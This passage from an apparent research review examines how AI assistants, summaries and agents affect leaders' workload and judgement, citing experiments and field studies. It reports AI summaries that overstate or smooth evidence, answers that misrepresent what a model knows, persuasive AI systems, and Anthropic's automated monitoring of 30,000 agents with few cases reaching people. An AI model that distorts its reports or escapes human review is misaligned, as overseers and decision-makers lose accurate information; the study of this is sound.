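The West Point experiment varied load by changing the time limit and hiding more of the aircraft, but it can't show whether overload made participants switch their answers more often. The harder rounds always came after the easier ones, and in some of them participants could no longer verify the advice. Participants who switched more often in those rounds might have been overloaded, or they might reasonably have relied on an adviser who seemed to know more. Kahn and colleagues therefore left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias.

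A cleaner test would give participants a second task in half of the rounds and keep the picture, time limit and advice the same. It would also need to measure how often they accept correct advice. In the invented example below, 95% of an assistant's advice is correct, and a supervisor who rejects correct advice always makes a mistake.

| | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Decisions that are right |
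|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet shift | 80% | 10% | 80.5% |
| Busy shift, supervisor accepts more of all advice | 95% | 25% | 94% |
| Busy shift, supervisor judges advice less well | 70% | 25% | 70% |

On both busy shifts, the supervisor follows wrong advice two and a half times as often as on the quiet one. Her decisions improve on one busy shift, because she also rejects good advice less often, but get worse on the other. An experiment that measured only how often people follow wrong advice would give the same result for both shifts.

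## Experiments on AI summaries and rankings

The West Point cadets could check each recommendation against the aircraft on their screens, but a leader usually can't check a summary this way because she reads it instead of the original reports. It therefore matters how often AI summaries change the meaning of their sources, and whether the changes are large enough to alter a decision.

### Broader claims

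Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten AI models, mostly of abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals. They checked whether each summary drew a broader conclusion than the original. Three changes counted as broadening:

- turning a result about particular people into a claim about a whole category
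- moving from the past tense to the present ("lowered" becomes "lowers")
- turning a finding into a recommendation

One abstract reported that a diabetes drug, at two specific weekly doses, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That claim omits the doses, the 26-week period and the placebo comparison, and the original conclusion doesn't mention safety.

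Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table gives the number of summaries of the same abstracts that contained one.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |

Asking the models for accuracy usually made broad conclusions more likely, and it roughly doubled their odds across all the abstract summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they drew broad conclusions. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained 40 broad conclusions, compared with 20 in the abstracts, so a larger test might well find a difference.

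These figures probably overstate how often a reader would be misled, since a change of tense alone counts as an error. They also leave out cases where a summary drops an important fact without broadening the conclusion.

### Changes in tone and emphasis

A summary can also report the right facts in the wrong tone. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that the tone differed between source and summary in 26% of cases. In 10%, the summary favoured the early part of the source. Reg's critical alarm was in the middle of page five of eight, where a summary of that kind would be more likely to miss it. (The paper also reports hallucinations in 60% of answers, but these were answers to questions about news from after the models' training, not summaries.)

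The six models were weak even for 2025. Five were open models, three of them small, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains the method. Another AI model labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted the pairs with different labels. Some of those differences may be labelling mistakes. If the labels were right 95% of the time and the mistakes were independent, nearly 10% of pairs would differ even if no summary had changed the tone.

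The earlier version also breaks down the changes by direction for four models. In summaries of product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. For news interviews, between 9% and 13% of summaries were neutral when the source was negative, and between 7% and 9% were negative when the source was neutral. The change from negative to neutral would be the most worrying for a leader, since it could make an alarming report sound routine.

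The researchers tried 18 remedies, and some made other problems worse. With one model, making negative words less likely cut tone changes in product reviews from 14.5% to 13.6% but raised the share of summaries that favoured the beginning of the text from 7% to 18%.

Software can catch some errors in summaries, such as a wrong name or a missing "not". According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), it still does not reliably detect altered quantities, events in the wrong order, or causes swapped with effects. In a control room, a summary that swaps cause and effect could lead a technician to repair the wrong equipment.

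### Tests of 2026 models

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied systems that search for sources and write reports from them. They use "smoothing" to mean stating a conclusion more firmly or broadly than the mixed evidence supports. This resembles March and Simon's uncertainty absorption, except that software does it instead of a subordinate.

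Their method extracts a report's main conclusions and searches the cited documents twice, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. An AI judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe. These are the results on the largest of their four sets of questions:

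| System | Conclusions scored | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 430 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 443 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 445 | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 435 | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 434 | 93% | 35% |

The differences between the systems are more reliable than the percentages, because a search for contrary evidence nearly always finds something and the judge then has to decide how much it matters. The percentages also cover only a report's conclusions, which are riskier than its plain statements of fact but are what a busy leader is most likely to read.

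Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so a long list of sources is little reassurance. Luna's scores were still among the best, but Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading the full documents can reduce smoothing.

AI models can overstate how much is already known about a question even when they can judge it correctly. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether models could tell that 40 research questions from newly accepted papers had not been studied before. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of them correctly when asked directly, but only 8% of its ordinary answers plainly stated that the question was open. The others made it sound partly studied. All six leading systems had a gap between their direct judgments and their ordinary answers, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. When 22 models received identical papers, the more capable ones tended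 to judge more accurately but had larger gaps.

A plant manager who asks what is known about a new repair method could thus get a page on loosely related tests instead of the useful answer, that nobody has tested it. To fix this, Zyskind built a fixed answer from the model's direct judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited. That raised Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%. The test used only research questions, but it suggests that a leader may learn more by asking a narrow question, such as whether anyone has tested the method, than by requesting an overview.

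### Effects on choices

An altered summary matters to a leader only if it changes what she does. Alessa and colleagues tested whether AI summaries affect shoppers' buying decisions, as described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

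Customers' likelihood of buying rose by 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, although the university describes them as 32% more likely to buy. But the researchers chose examples in which the summary had changed the tone drastically, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the paper, only about 1% to 2% of product summaries made that particular change. If 2% of summaries did so, each raised purchases by 32 points and the others had no effect, purchases would rise by about 0.6 points overall. Even a rare reversal could matter a great deal to a manager if it occurred in the summary of a safety report.

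Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, gave 278 American adults both the AI summary and the reviews, so their influence can be compared. Participants imagined buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. They rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after reading either the summary or the reviews, and again after reading the other. In some cases, the researchers made the two conflict by reversing the wording of a real summary so that, for example, the camera's fast autofocus became slow.

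People's opinions moved towards the summary, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. The order in which people read them mattered most. The summary had more influence if people read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position and could overturn an impression the summary had created.

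This is encouraging for leaders who read the source after the summary. But Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to open the links below it, which gives them less chance to correct a mistaken impression. Designers have tried to make reading the sources easier by showing them beside the summary. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so a leader who says she uses summaries only for orientation may be wrong.

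Summaries may also hide disagreement. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study by Govers and others in which AI summaries made readers think polarised online discussions were balanced. Similarly, a chief executive who reads a summary of her department heads' comments could fail to notice that they are split into two camps.

### Position on the page

Software can influence readers just by reordering items. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect*, reported that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the effect of an AI summary's position among search results.

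In one experiment, 2,004 people saw mock search results on debated health issues. Some pages had no summary, and others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasised either benefits or harms. The summaries shifted attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 60% of it.

Stated intentions and support for policies changed less. They changed significantly only when the summary emphasised harms, by just over a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not itself significant, so these results do not show that emphasising harms is more persuasive than emphasising benefits.

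Moving the summary from the middle to the top had a smaller effect. It strengthened the shift in attitudes by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. On a single page, the content of a summary seems to matter more than its position. But if a supervisor has time for only ten alerts from a ranked list of 60, the ranking determines which ones she sees.

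Xu and colleagues found that summaries emphasising benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who knew less about the issue, but they did not find this for summaries emphasising harms. Leaders who know their field well may therefore be somewhat harder to sway, though the experiment can't establish that.

### Repetition in the source material

All of these choices were hypothetical, but data from Amazon show what may happen when people spend their own money. In *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews because the software looks for themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than honest ones do. They find that after Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of sellers who appear to manipulate reviews improved more than their competitors'.

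Sellers don't admit to buying reviews, so the researchers had to infer which products were affected. They also could not assign summaries to products at random, so something else may have helped those sellers at the same time. The proposed mechanism is still plausible, and it would matter outside shopping. If six regional managers paste the same sentence from head office into their reports, a summary may present it as six independent findings and give much less space to the one manager who described what she saw.

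### Deliberate slant

As far as anyone knows, most errors in AI summaries are accidental. But someone who wants to influence a leader can slant a summary deliberately and keep adjusting it until it works. Experiments on this show what is possible, but not how often it happens.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. A director who drafts a memo with an assistant might similarly come to believe some of its suggestions, although she usually starts with firmer views on her own business.

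Later research supports the general finding but does not repeat the experiment. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports that talking with biased models affected people's political decisions, and that people who knew more about AI were only slightly less affected.

Writing assistants can also mislead readers. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs on political issues with and without help from one of three leading models. The help distorted how readers perceived the writers and their opinions. If the same happens with reports at work, a leader could misjudge how strongly her staff feel about a plan even when she reads their reports rather than summaries.

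The most extreme test of deliberate influence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers instructed AI systems to change people's minds in text conversations, and compared them with human persuaders, including elite debaters who had cash incentives and time to prepare. Some of the debaters were world champions. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

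The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. An assistant that discusses a decision with a leader for 15 minutes could have this advantage, but a two-line summary would not. Because the researchers instructed the systems to persuade, the figures don't show how much an ordinary summary changes a reader's views.

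### Compared with human briefers

Judging AI summaries against perfect ones would be unfair, because human staff also leave things out and slant their reports. Peters and Chin-Yee cite several studies in which scientists and science reporters often exaggerated or overgeneralised research findings.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries directly with expert ones, using 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries did not contain significantly more broad conclusions than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries, which came from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, as in the experts' summaries. But these experts were writing for other experts. Peters and Chin-Yee note that press offices and marketing departments have stronger reasons to exaggerate, and so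 does a manager who reports on her own project.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which summary is better, as they are with assistants that agree with the user. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 275 Australians saw two summaries of a medical consultation, one by GPT-4 and one by a clinician, and 71% preferred the AI's. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that a model had edited, compared with 27% to 28% each for those written entirely by a person or by a model. Neither result shows that the preferred version was more accurate.

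The experiments on choices compared AI summaries with the original text or with no summary, but not with human summaries of the same material, so they can't show whether a leader would decide better with a human briefer. Most participants were members of the public whose choices had no consequences for them, and none of the experiments studied senior leaders. Leaders know more about the subject than the participants did and can question the people who wrote the reports, but they also read far more summaries in a day and have less time to open the sources.

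Without AI summaries, even flawed ones, an overloaded leader may have to leave most reports unread. Suppose a manager receives 40 reports, 4 of which mention a serious problem, and has time to read either 8 reports in full or summaries of all 40. If she picks 8 reports at random, she will find an average of 0.8 problems. If she reads the summaries and each has a 70% chance of mentioning the problem in its report, she will find an average of 2.8. She would find more problems by reading the summaries as long as they included more than 20% of the problems.

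The calculation overstates the benefit of summaries if her staff already mark the urgent reports, because she would then read those 8 first. It also assumes that every problem is equally likely to make it into the summary. The tests of smoothing suggest that a tentative warning is more likely to be lost than a firm one. A summary might well keep "the pump has failed" but drop "one sensor in four reads high", even though only the second warning comes early enough for the manager to prevent an accident.

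## Measurements of assistants in everyday use

In real workplaces, managers and researchers can rarely tell which warnings an AI assistant failed to pass on, because nobody keeps a list of what should have reached the manager. Employers do record when staff finish their notes, how long they spend on email and who approved what, so most studies of assistants in everyday use measure time and output. Only a few ask people how heavy their mental load felt.

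### Notes in emergency departments

Emergency doctors have to write a note on every patient, often hours after seeing them. An "ambient scribe" listens to the conversation and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects and signs. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied the introduction of a scribe made by Abridge in 14 emergency departments of Inova, a health system in Virginia. The study was observational, and clinicians decided when to switch the scribe on. About half of the 329 clinicians used it at least once between May 2024 and June 2025.

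The researchers sent everyone a short form of NASA-TLX two weeks before the scribe arrived and again eight weeks after.

| Scale (0 to 100) | Before (25 people) | After (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 67.4 | 30.3 |
| Temporal demand | 77.4 | 33.0 |
| Effort | 71.6 | 32.3 |
| **Average** | **72.1** | **31.9** |

A fall of 40 points is large, but the two groups were mostly different people. All 15 clinicians in the second group used the scribe, and another 151 used it but did not answer the survey. If the load on those 151 was as high as the first group's, the average for all users would have fallen by less than four points. That assumption is extreme, but the survey can't rule it out with a response rate under 5%. Some fall is plausible, because Kashiouris and colleagues cite studies of scribes elsewhere, including randomised ones, that also found lower load.

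The short form also leaves out frustration, which is the scale most likely to rise if the drafts contain irritating mistakes.

Computer logs cover far more people than the survey. For 164 clinicians, the researchers compared each person's AI-drafted notes with their ordinary notes. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-drafted note, but editing took about ten seconds longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This pattern would be expected if checking had replaced some of the typing.

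The editing measure can't settle this. It starts once a first draft exists, so it misses any time the scribe saved on writing that draft. It also stops after 60 seconds without a keystroke or mouse movement, so it may miss some of the time a doctor spends reading a draft closely.

Kashiouris and colleagues argue that a scribe may redistribute mental work instead of removing it. Clinicians write less, but they have to spot subtle errors, omissions and distortions in a text they did not write. The researchers did not measure this extra work or check whether the signed notes were accurate, so a doctor who signed a draft after a quick look would appear efficient in the logs.

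The scribe's clearest benefit was that people finished their notes sooner, by 3.4 hours for admitted patients and 6.0 hours for those who went home. Doctors have to remember an unfinished note during the next case, so finishing sooner could lower load even if editing takes as long as before. A larger share of patients also gave doctors the top rating for listening when the scribe was on (82.0% against 76.6%), so doctors may have given patients some of the attention they saved.

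Clinicians used the scribe somewhat less for the most critical patients, who accounted for 1.0% of visits with AI notes and 1.9% of other visits. About a quarter of recordings never led to a note. The paper's count of 26,583 AI notes is also hard to reconcile with its count of 42,610 visits that had at least one.

All seven researchers work for Inova, which introduced the scribe, and one of them ran the training. They declared no conflict of interest with Abridge or with Epic, which supplies the hospitals' records system. Some emergency doctors direct a whole department during their shift, but the study concerns the load of writing notes. A department head who spends little time on notes would have less to gain from the scribe.

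### Mental health assessments

Some services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) use a chatbot, Limbic Access, before the patient and the practitioner meet, whereas a scribe works on a conversation that has already taken place. The chatbot asks patients about their symptoms, chooses further questionnaires based on their answers, and sends the practitioner a report with a risk level, the most likely problems and the questionnaire scores.

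*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 131 practitioners in nine NHS talking-therapy services. Each practitioner answered once, thinking back over the past 30 days, and rated their load during assessments with and without the chatbot's report. On a scale from 0 to 6, average load was 3.5 with the report and 3.9 without it. On a scale from 0 to 100, those averages would be about 58 and 65. This difference is far smaller than the one in the emergency departments and is based on many more people.

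Mircea and colleagues also published results for each question, which few studies do. Practitioners rated mental demand, time pressure and negative feelings lower with the report, but their ratings of how hard they had to work did not differ significantly. They seem to have felt less rushed and better prepared while putting in about the same effort.

Whether AI caused the benefit is less clear. Patients who came by other routes often arrived with only basic details and a few lines of free text, so the survey compares full, structured reports with sparse ones. A paper form with the same questions might have helped nearly as much. The patients were also not randomly assigned to a route, so the groups may have differed. People who refer themselves through a chatbot may be younger or have simpler problems.

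The practitioners also knew which assessments had involved the tool, and had to rely on memory for both kinds. The study did not measure whether their assessments were right. A report that names a likely diagnosis before the appointment could steer the conversation towards that diagnosis, and a practitioner who followed a wrong suggestion might remember the assessment as easy.

According to the paper's summary, heavier workloads magnified the benefits, but the detailed results show this for how easy people found the tasks and not for load. Load fell more among people who saw the chatbot's reports more often. The benefit may grow with practice, or people who like the reports may remember them more favorably.

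Limbic, which sells the chatbot, is among the authors' affiliations, and Limbic's *Sharing the load* calls the study the company's own paper. More than 90% of the participants had been in their posts for under five years. For a clinical lead, the timing is probably the most useful part. Practitioners get the report before the work starts, and it replaces questions they would otherwise have to ask, so it absorbs information in Simon's sense. Patients now do part of the work by answering the questions at home.

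### Email, meetings and ministers' papers

Office assistants have had a stronger kind of test, a randomised experiment. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 firms, some of whom were randomly given Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot summarises email threads and meetings and drafts documents inside the programs people already use. In the second half of the six-month experiment, workers who used it spent about two hours less on email each week. They also worked less outside normal hours. An earlier version of the paper reported no significant change in meeting time.

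According to the researchers, this pattern arises because anyone can change how they read email, but shortening a meeting requires the agreement of everyone in it. Senior managers tend to spend more of their week in meetings than their staff do, so a manager who gives Copilot to one department may save its members some reading but leave her own calendar as full as before.

Random assignment makes it likely that Copilot caused the saving, although Microsoft sells the product and employed several of the researchers. The experiment measured hours, not mental load. People could have spent two hours less on email because they understood the same messages faster, or because they read a thread's summary and missed an objection in one of its messages. Both would look the same in an email program's logs.

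Governments have relied more on people's own estimates. In a trial in late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants had Copilot for three months and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot and found no robust evidence that the time saved made the department more productive. People may not know how long a task would have taken without the assistant, and they may forget the minutes they spent correcting a draft.

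The UK Cabinet Office's AI team built Redbox, a tool closer to a leader's work. Officials can use it to summarise documents and prepare briefings. No published study seems to have measured whether it reduced anyone's mental load or changed a minister's decisions.

Redbox may have little effect on ministers even if it works well. If an official uses it to write the one page that a minister already gets, the official saves time but the minister has as much to read as before. The official may also be less able to answer the minister's questions from memory after reading a summary of ten papers instead of the papers themselves.

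### Grid operators

Few AI assistants are in daily use in control rooms, and measurements of them are even rarer. GridOptions, at the Dutch operator TenneT, is one of the first used in a control room for a high-voltage grid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first. Britain's system operator, NESO, looked at comparable tools and found that they were still used only in test environments or for limited support in control rooms.

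The GridOptions software deals with congestion, which occurs when more power is due to flow through a line or transformer than it can safely carry. An overload can spread and cause a blackout. For congestion expected within the next 24 hours, the software proposes ways to reroute power by switching equipment at substations. It presents several strategies with the evidence for and against each, which is meant to encourage operators to compare them instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. Operators still make every decision and arrange the switching by telephone.

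In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested the tool with all eight of its users, who are TenneT's senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four needed no help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed.

Three of the eight then did freer tasks and filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Their average workload was 0.0 out of 100. The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first test, and the tasks did not come from a difficult shift. A score of zero also can't go any lower, so it couldn't show whether a better version of GridOptions reduced workload further. Nobody rated the same work without the tool, so the study can't show that GridOptions reduced workload.

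Recordings of the three operators are more informative, because they show at which steps the operators check the grid. An operator first opens an overview of the next day, finds the hours with congestion, asks for details and looks at which equipment is overloaded and by how much. She then adds the assistant's proposals and repeats nearly the same steps for the strategy that looks best. With the assistant, she avoids a search for solutions that can be long, but she inspects the grid twice. Operators sometimes skipped the last steps, which display the exact switching actions, because they already knew those actions.

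The developers' description, *GridOptions Tool*, reports that the tool's strategies are a significant improvement on those operators already knew. That claim concerns the quality of the plans. Whether operators choose better plans depends on how they respond to poor proposals. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a poor proposal, and add that a more stressful situation might give different results.

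TenneT took part in the evaluation, which had European Union research funding. The result applies to shift supervisors better than most do, since the participants were senior staff in their own control room. But they were planning ahead, while Reg was dealing with an emergency. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis on such control rooms, describes operators who face more frequent congestion, narrower safety margins and information scattered over many systems. An assistant could work very well for one of those problems while operators still had to divide their attention among the others.

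### Maven and the size of a military staff

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and other sources, and helps staff find and choose targets. The 20-person team in the XVIII Airborne Corps that Pfaff mentions used this system. According to his source, Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), the team matched the performance of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the Iraq War. The corps also set a goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour.

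These claims are about speed and staff numbers. They compare exercises with a real war, and they don't measure how loaded the commander or the remaining 20 people were. This matters because a staff can become a hundred times smaller while the load on each member goes up. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision, but a commander who had to approve all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. Those decisions would include rejecting targets, and many could be easy.

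### Reviewing what AI produces

Software companies keep unusually complete records of who checks what. A programmer who wants to change a product's code submits a "pull request", and a colleague usually reviews the change before it is added. Reviewers are often senior and decide whether other people's work is good enough, so their job is more like a manager's than a typical programmer's job is.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

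The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines of code to 61. A reviewer who read everything would therefore have had roughly three and a half times as many lines to read.

They did not read everything. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Applied to the growth in volume, those percentages give the following picture:

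| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| **All pull requests** | **100** | **310** |

Commented reviews rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still wrote about three a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. AI reviewers commented on about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. Reviewers may already have been giving as much close attention as they could, so that nearly all the extra work was approved without comment or left to software.

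So far the company has seen no obvious damage. The share of pull requests it accepted fell from 91% at the start to 85% at the end, which He and colleagues regard as a slight fall, and the share that undid an earlier change did not rise. Many of the lost reviews may have had little value. Alternatively, some faults may take longer than a few months to surface, or staff may have repaired them without undoing the original change. He and colleagues had no data on defects or outages, so they claim only that quality did not suddenly drop.

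The study's evidence is strongest on output, because it compares developers before and after they began using AI with colleagues whose use did not change over the same months. The figures on reviewing only describe one company before and after, without a comparison group. The company bought AI tools without limits and wanted the experiment to succeed. It gave the researchers its data but had no part in the analysis.

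Managers' own output of pull requests rose by about 86% when they adopted AI, more than for any other group, though the sample included only 42 managers and many had written little code before. He and colleagues suggest that AI let managers return to hands-on work. Programming adds to their tasks, however, and may leave them less attention for the people and agents they supervise.

Public projects show a similar decline in checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the typical rate for those with traces of AI was about 8 points lower. That gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so it seems to come from a small number of very productive people. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators",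 the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such AI tools were in use, and it later fell below 30%. Some of these people have always worked with little supervision, and AI has given them much more to submit.

### Thirty thousand agents

AI companies now run far more agents than any of the fan-out experiments did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000. OpenAI has said its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once.

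Software does nearly all the monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic. One monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000. A second monitor checks finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

Fifty cases a week is a light load, which one employee could review in two days at a quarter of an hour each. But this is reassuring only if few of the other 99,950 cases need human attention. If one in a thousand of them contained a problem that only a human would recognise, people would miss about 100 such cases a week, twice the number they review. Anthropic's figures don't show the true proportion, which could be far lower.

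The figure of 30,000 agents also isn't enough to calculate a fan-out, because the reports don't say how many people share the supervision. Each supervisor would have ten agents if there were 3,000 supervisors, and a hundred if there were 300. The reports also don't say how often an agent stops to wait for a person, or how long the person takes to answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, which summarises an Anthropic report from June 2026, says human code review has become the new bottleneck at the company, which suggests there is a queue.

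Neither Anthropic's disclosure nor the study by He and colleagues measures how loaded the reviewers feel or how hard they think, though in surveys some people who oversee AI do report fatigue. The doubling of pull requests per reviewer shows only that each reviewer has more tasks. Someone who approves a change without comment may have spent twenty minutes on it and found nothing wrong, or may have only glanced at the title. The company's records look the same in both cases, although only the careful reviewer would be badly overloaded by now. Planting errors in the changes could help tell the two reviewers apart.

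### Skill after a period with AI

Records of output can sometimes reveal a harm that develops more slowly, the loss of practice that Bainbridge predicted. The best-known example is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in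 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A six-point drop is unlikely to be chance, but the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Doctors doing nearly twice as many examinations may be more tired or hurried, and either could make them miss adenomas without any loss of skill.

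The examinations with AI give some support to this objection. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier. Software that marks suspicious spots ought to raise the rate, so something else may have lowered it for everyone, such as the heavier workload or a different mix of patients. Or the doctors' own searching may have worsened so much that the software could not make up for it.

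A change of habit seems more likely than a loss of skill, because three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill and they still did almost half of their examinations without help. Doctors who are used to seeing a marker on the screen may search less actively on days without the software, which would be the passivity that Endsley and Kiris suspected in their experiment. If so, the effect might fade after a few weeks without the software, which a follow-up of the same doctors could test.

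Clinics discovered the drop in detection only because they routinely track each doctor's adenoma detection rate. Few organisations count the problems that a manager notices in a full report, so a similar decline in a manager who had read summaries for a year would probably go unrecorded.

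## Surveys and interviews with people who supervise AI

Managers usually know when they are exhausted, but they may not notice that they have become worse at spotting problems. Company records don't show exhaustion, so researchers have to ask about it. Surveys and interviews are a good way to learn how supervising AI feels, but they are much weaker evidence of what causes the feeling, and they can't show whether tired people make worse decisions.

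### "AI brain fry"

Researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside published the best-known survey in Harvard Business Review in March 2026. The survey covered 1,488 US workers at large companies, according to BCG's notice about the article, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the researchers asked whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14% said yes. They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

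Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that jobs with high oversight were associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These are modest relative differences between averages. On a five-point scale, for example, 14% more effort would raise an average from 3.0 to about 3.4.

The researchers' explanation resembles the reasoning behind fan-out. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* quotes them as saying that oversight and a growing workload together widen an employee's "sphere of accountability". The person must watch more results from more tools in the same time. People reported higher productivity with a second AI tool and slightly higher productivity again with a third, but those with four or more reported lower productivity.

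The survey also found less burnout where AI had taken over routine or repetitive tasks. This is consistent with the finding on fatigue because the researchers treat burnout and mental fatigue as different conditions. Burnout questionnaires mainly cover physical and emotional distress, while mental fatigue comes from overusing attention and working memory. ITPro reports that automating routine work did not necessarily reduce mental fatigue, though Axios suggests that it can.

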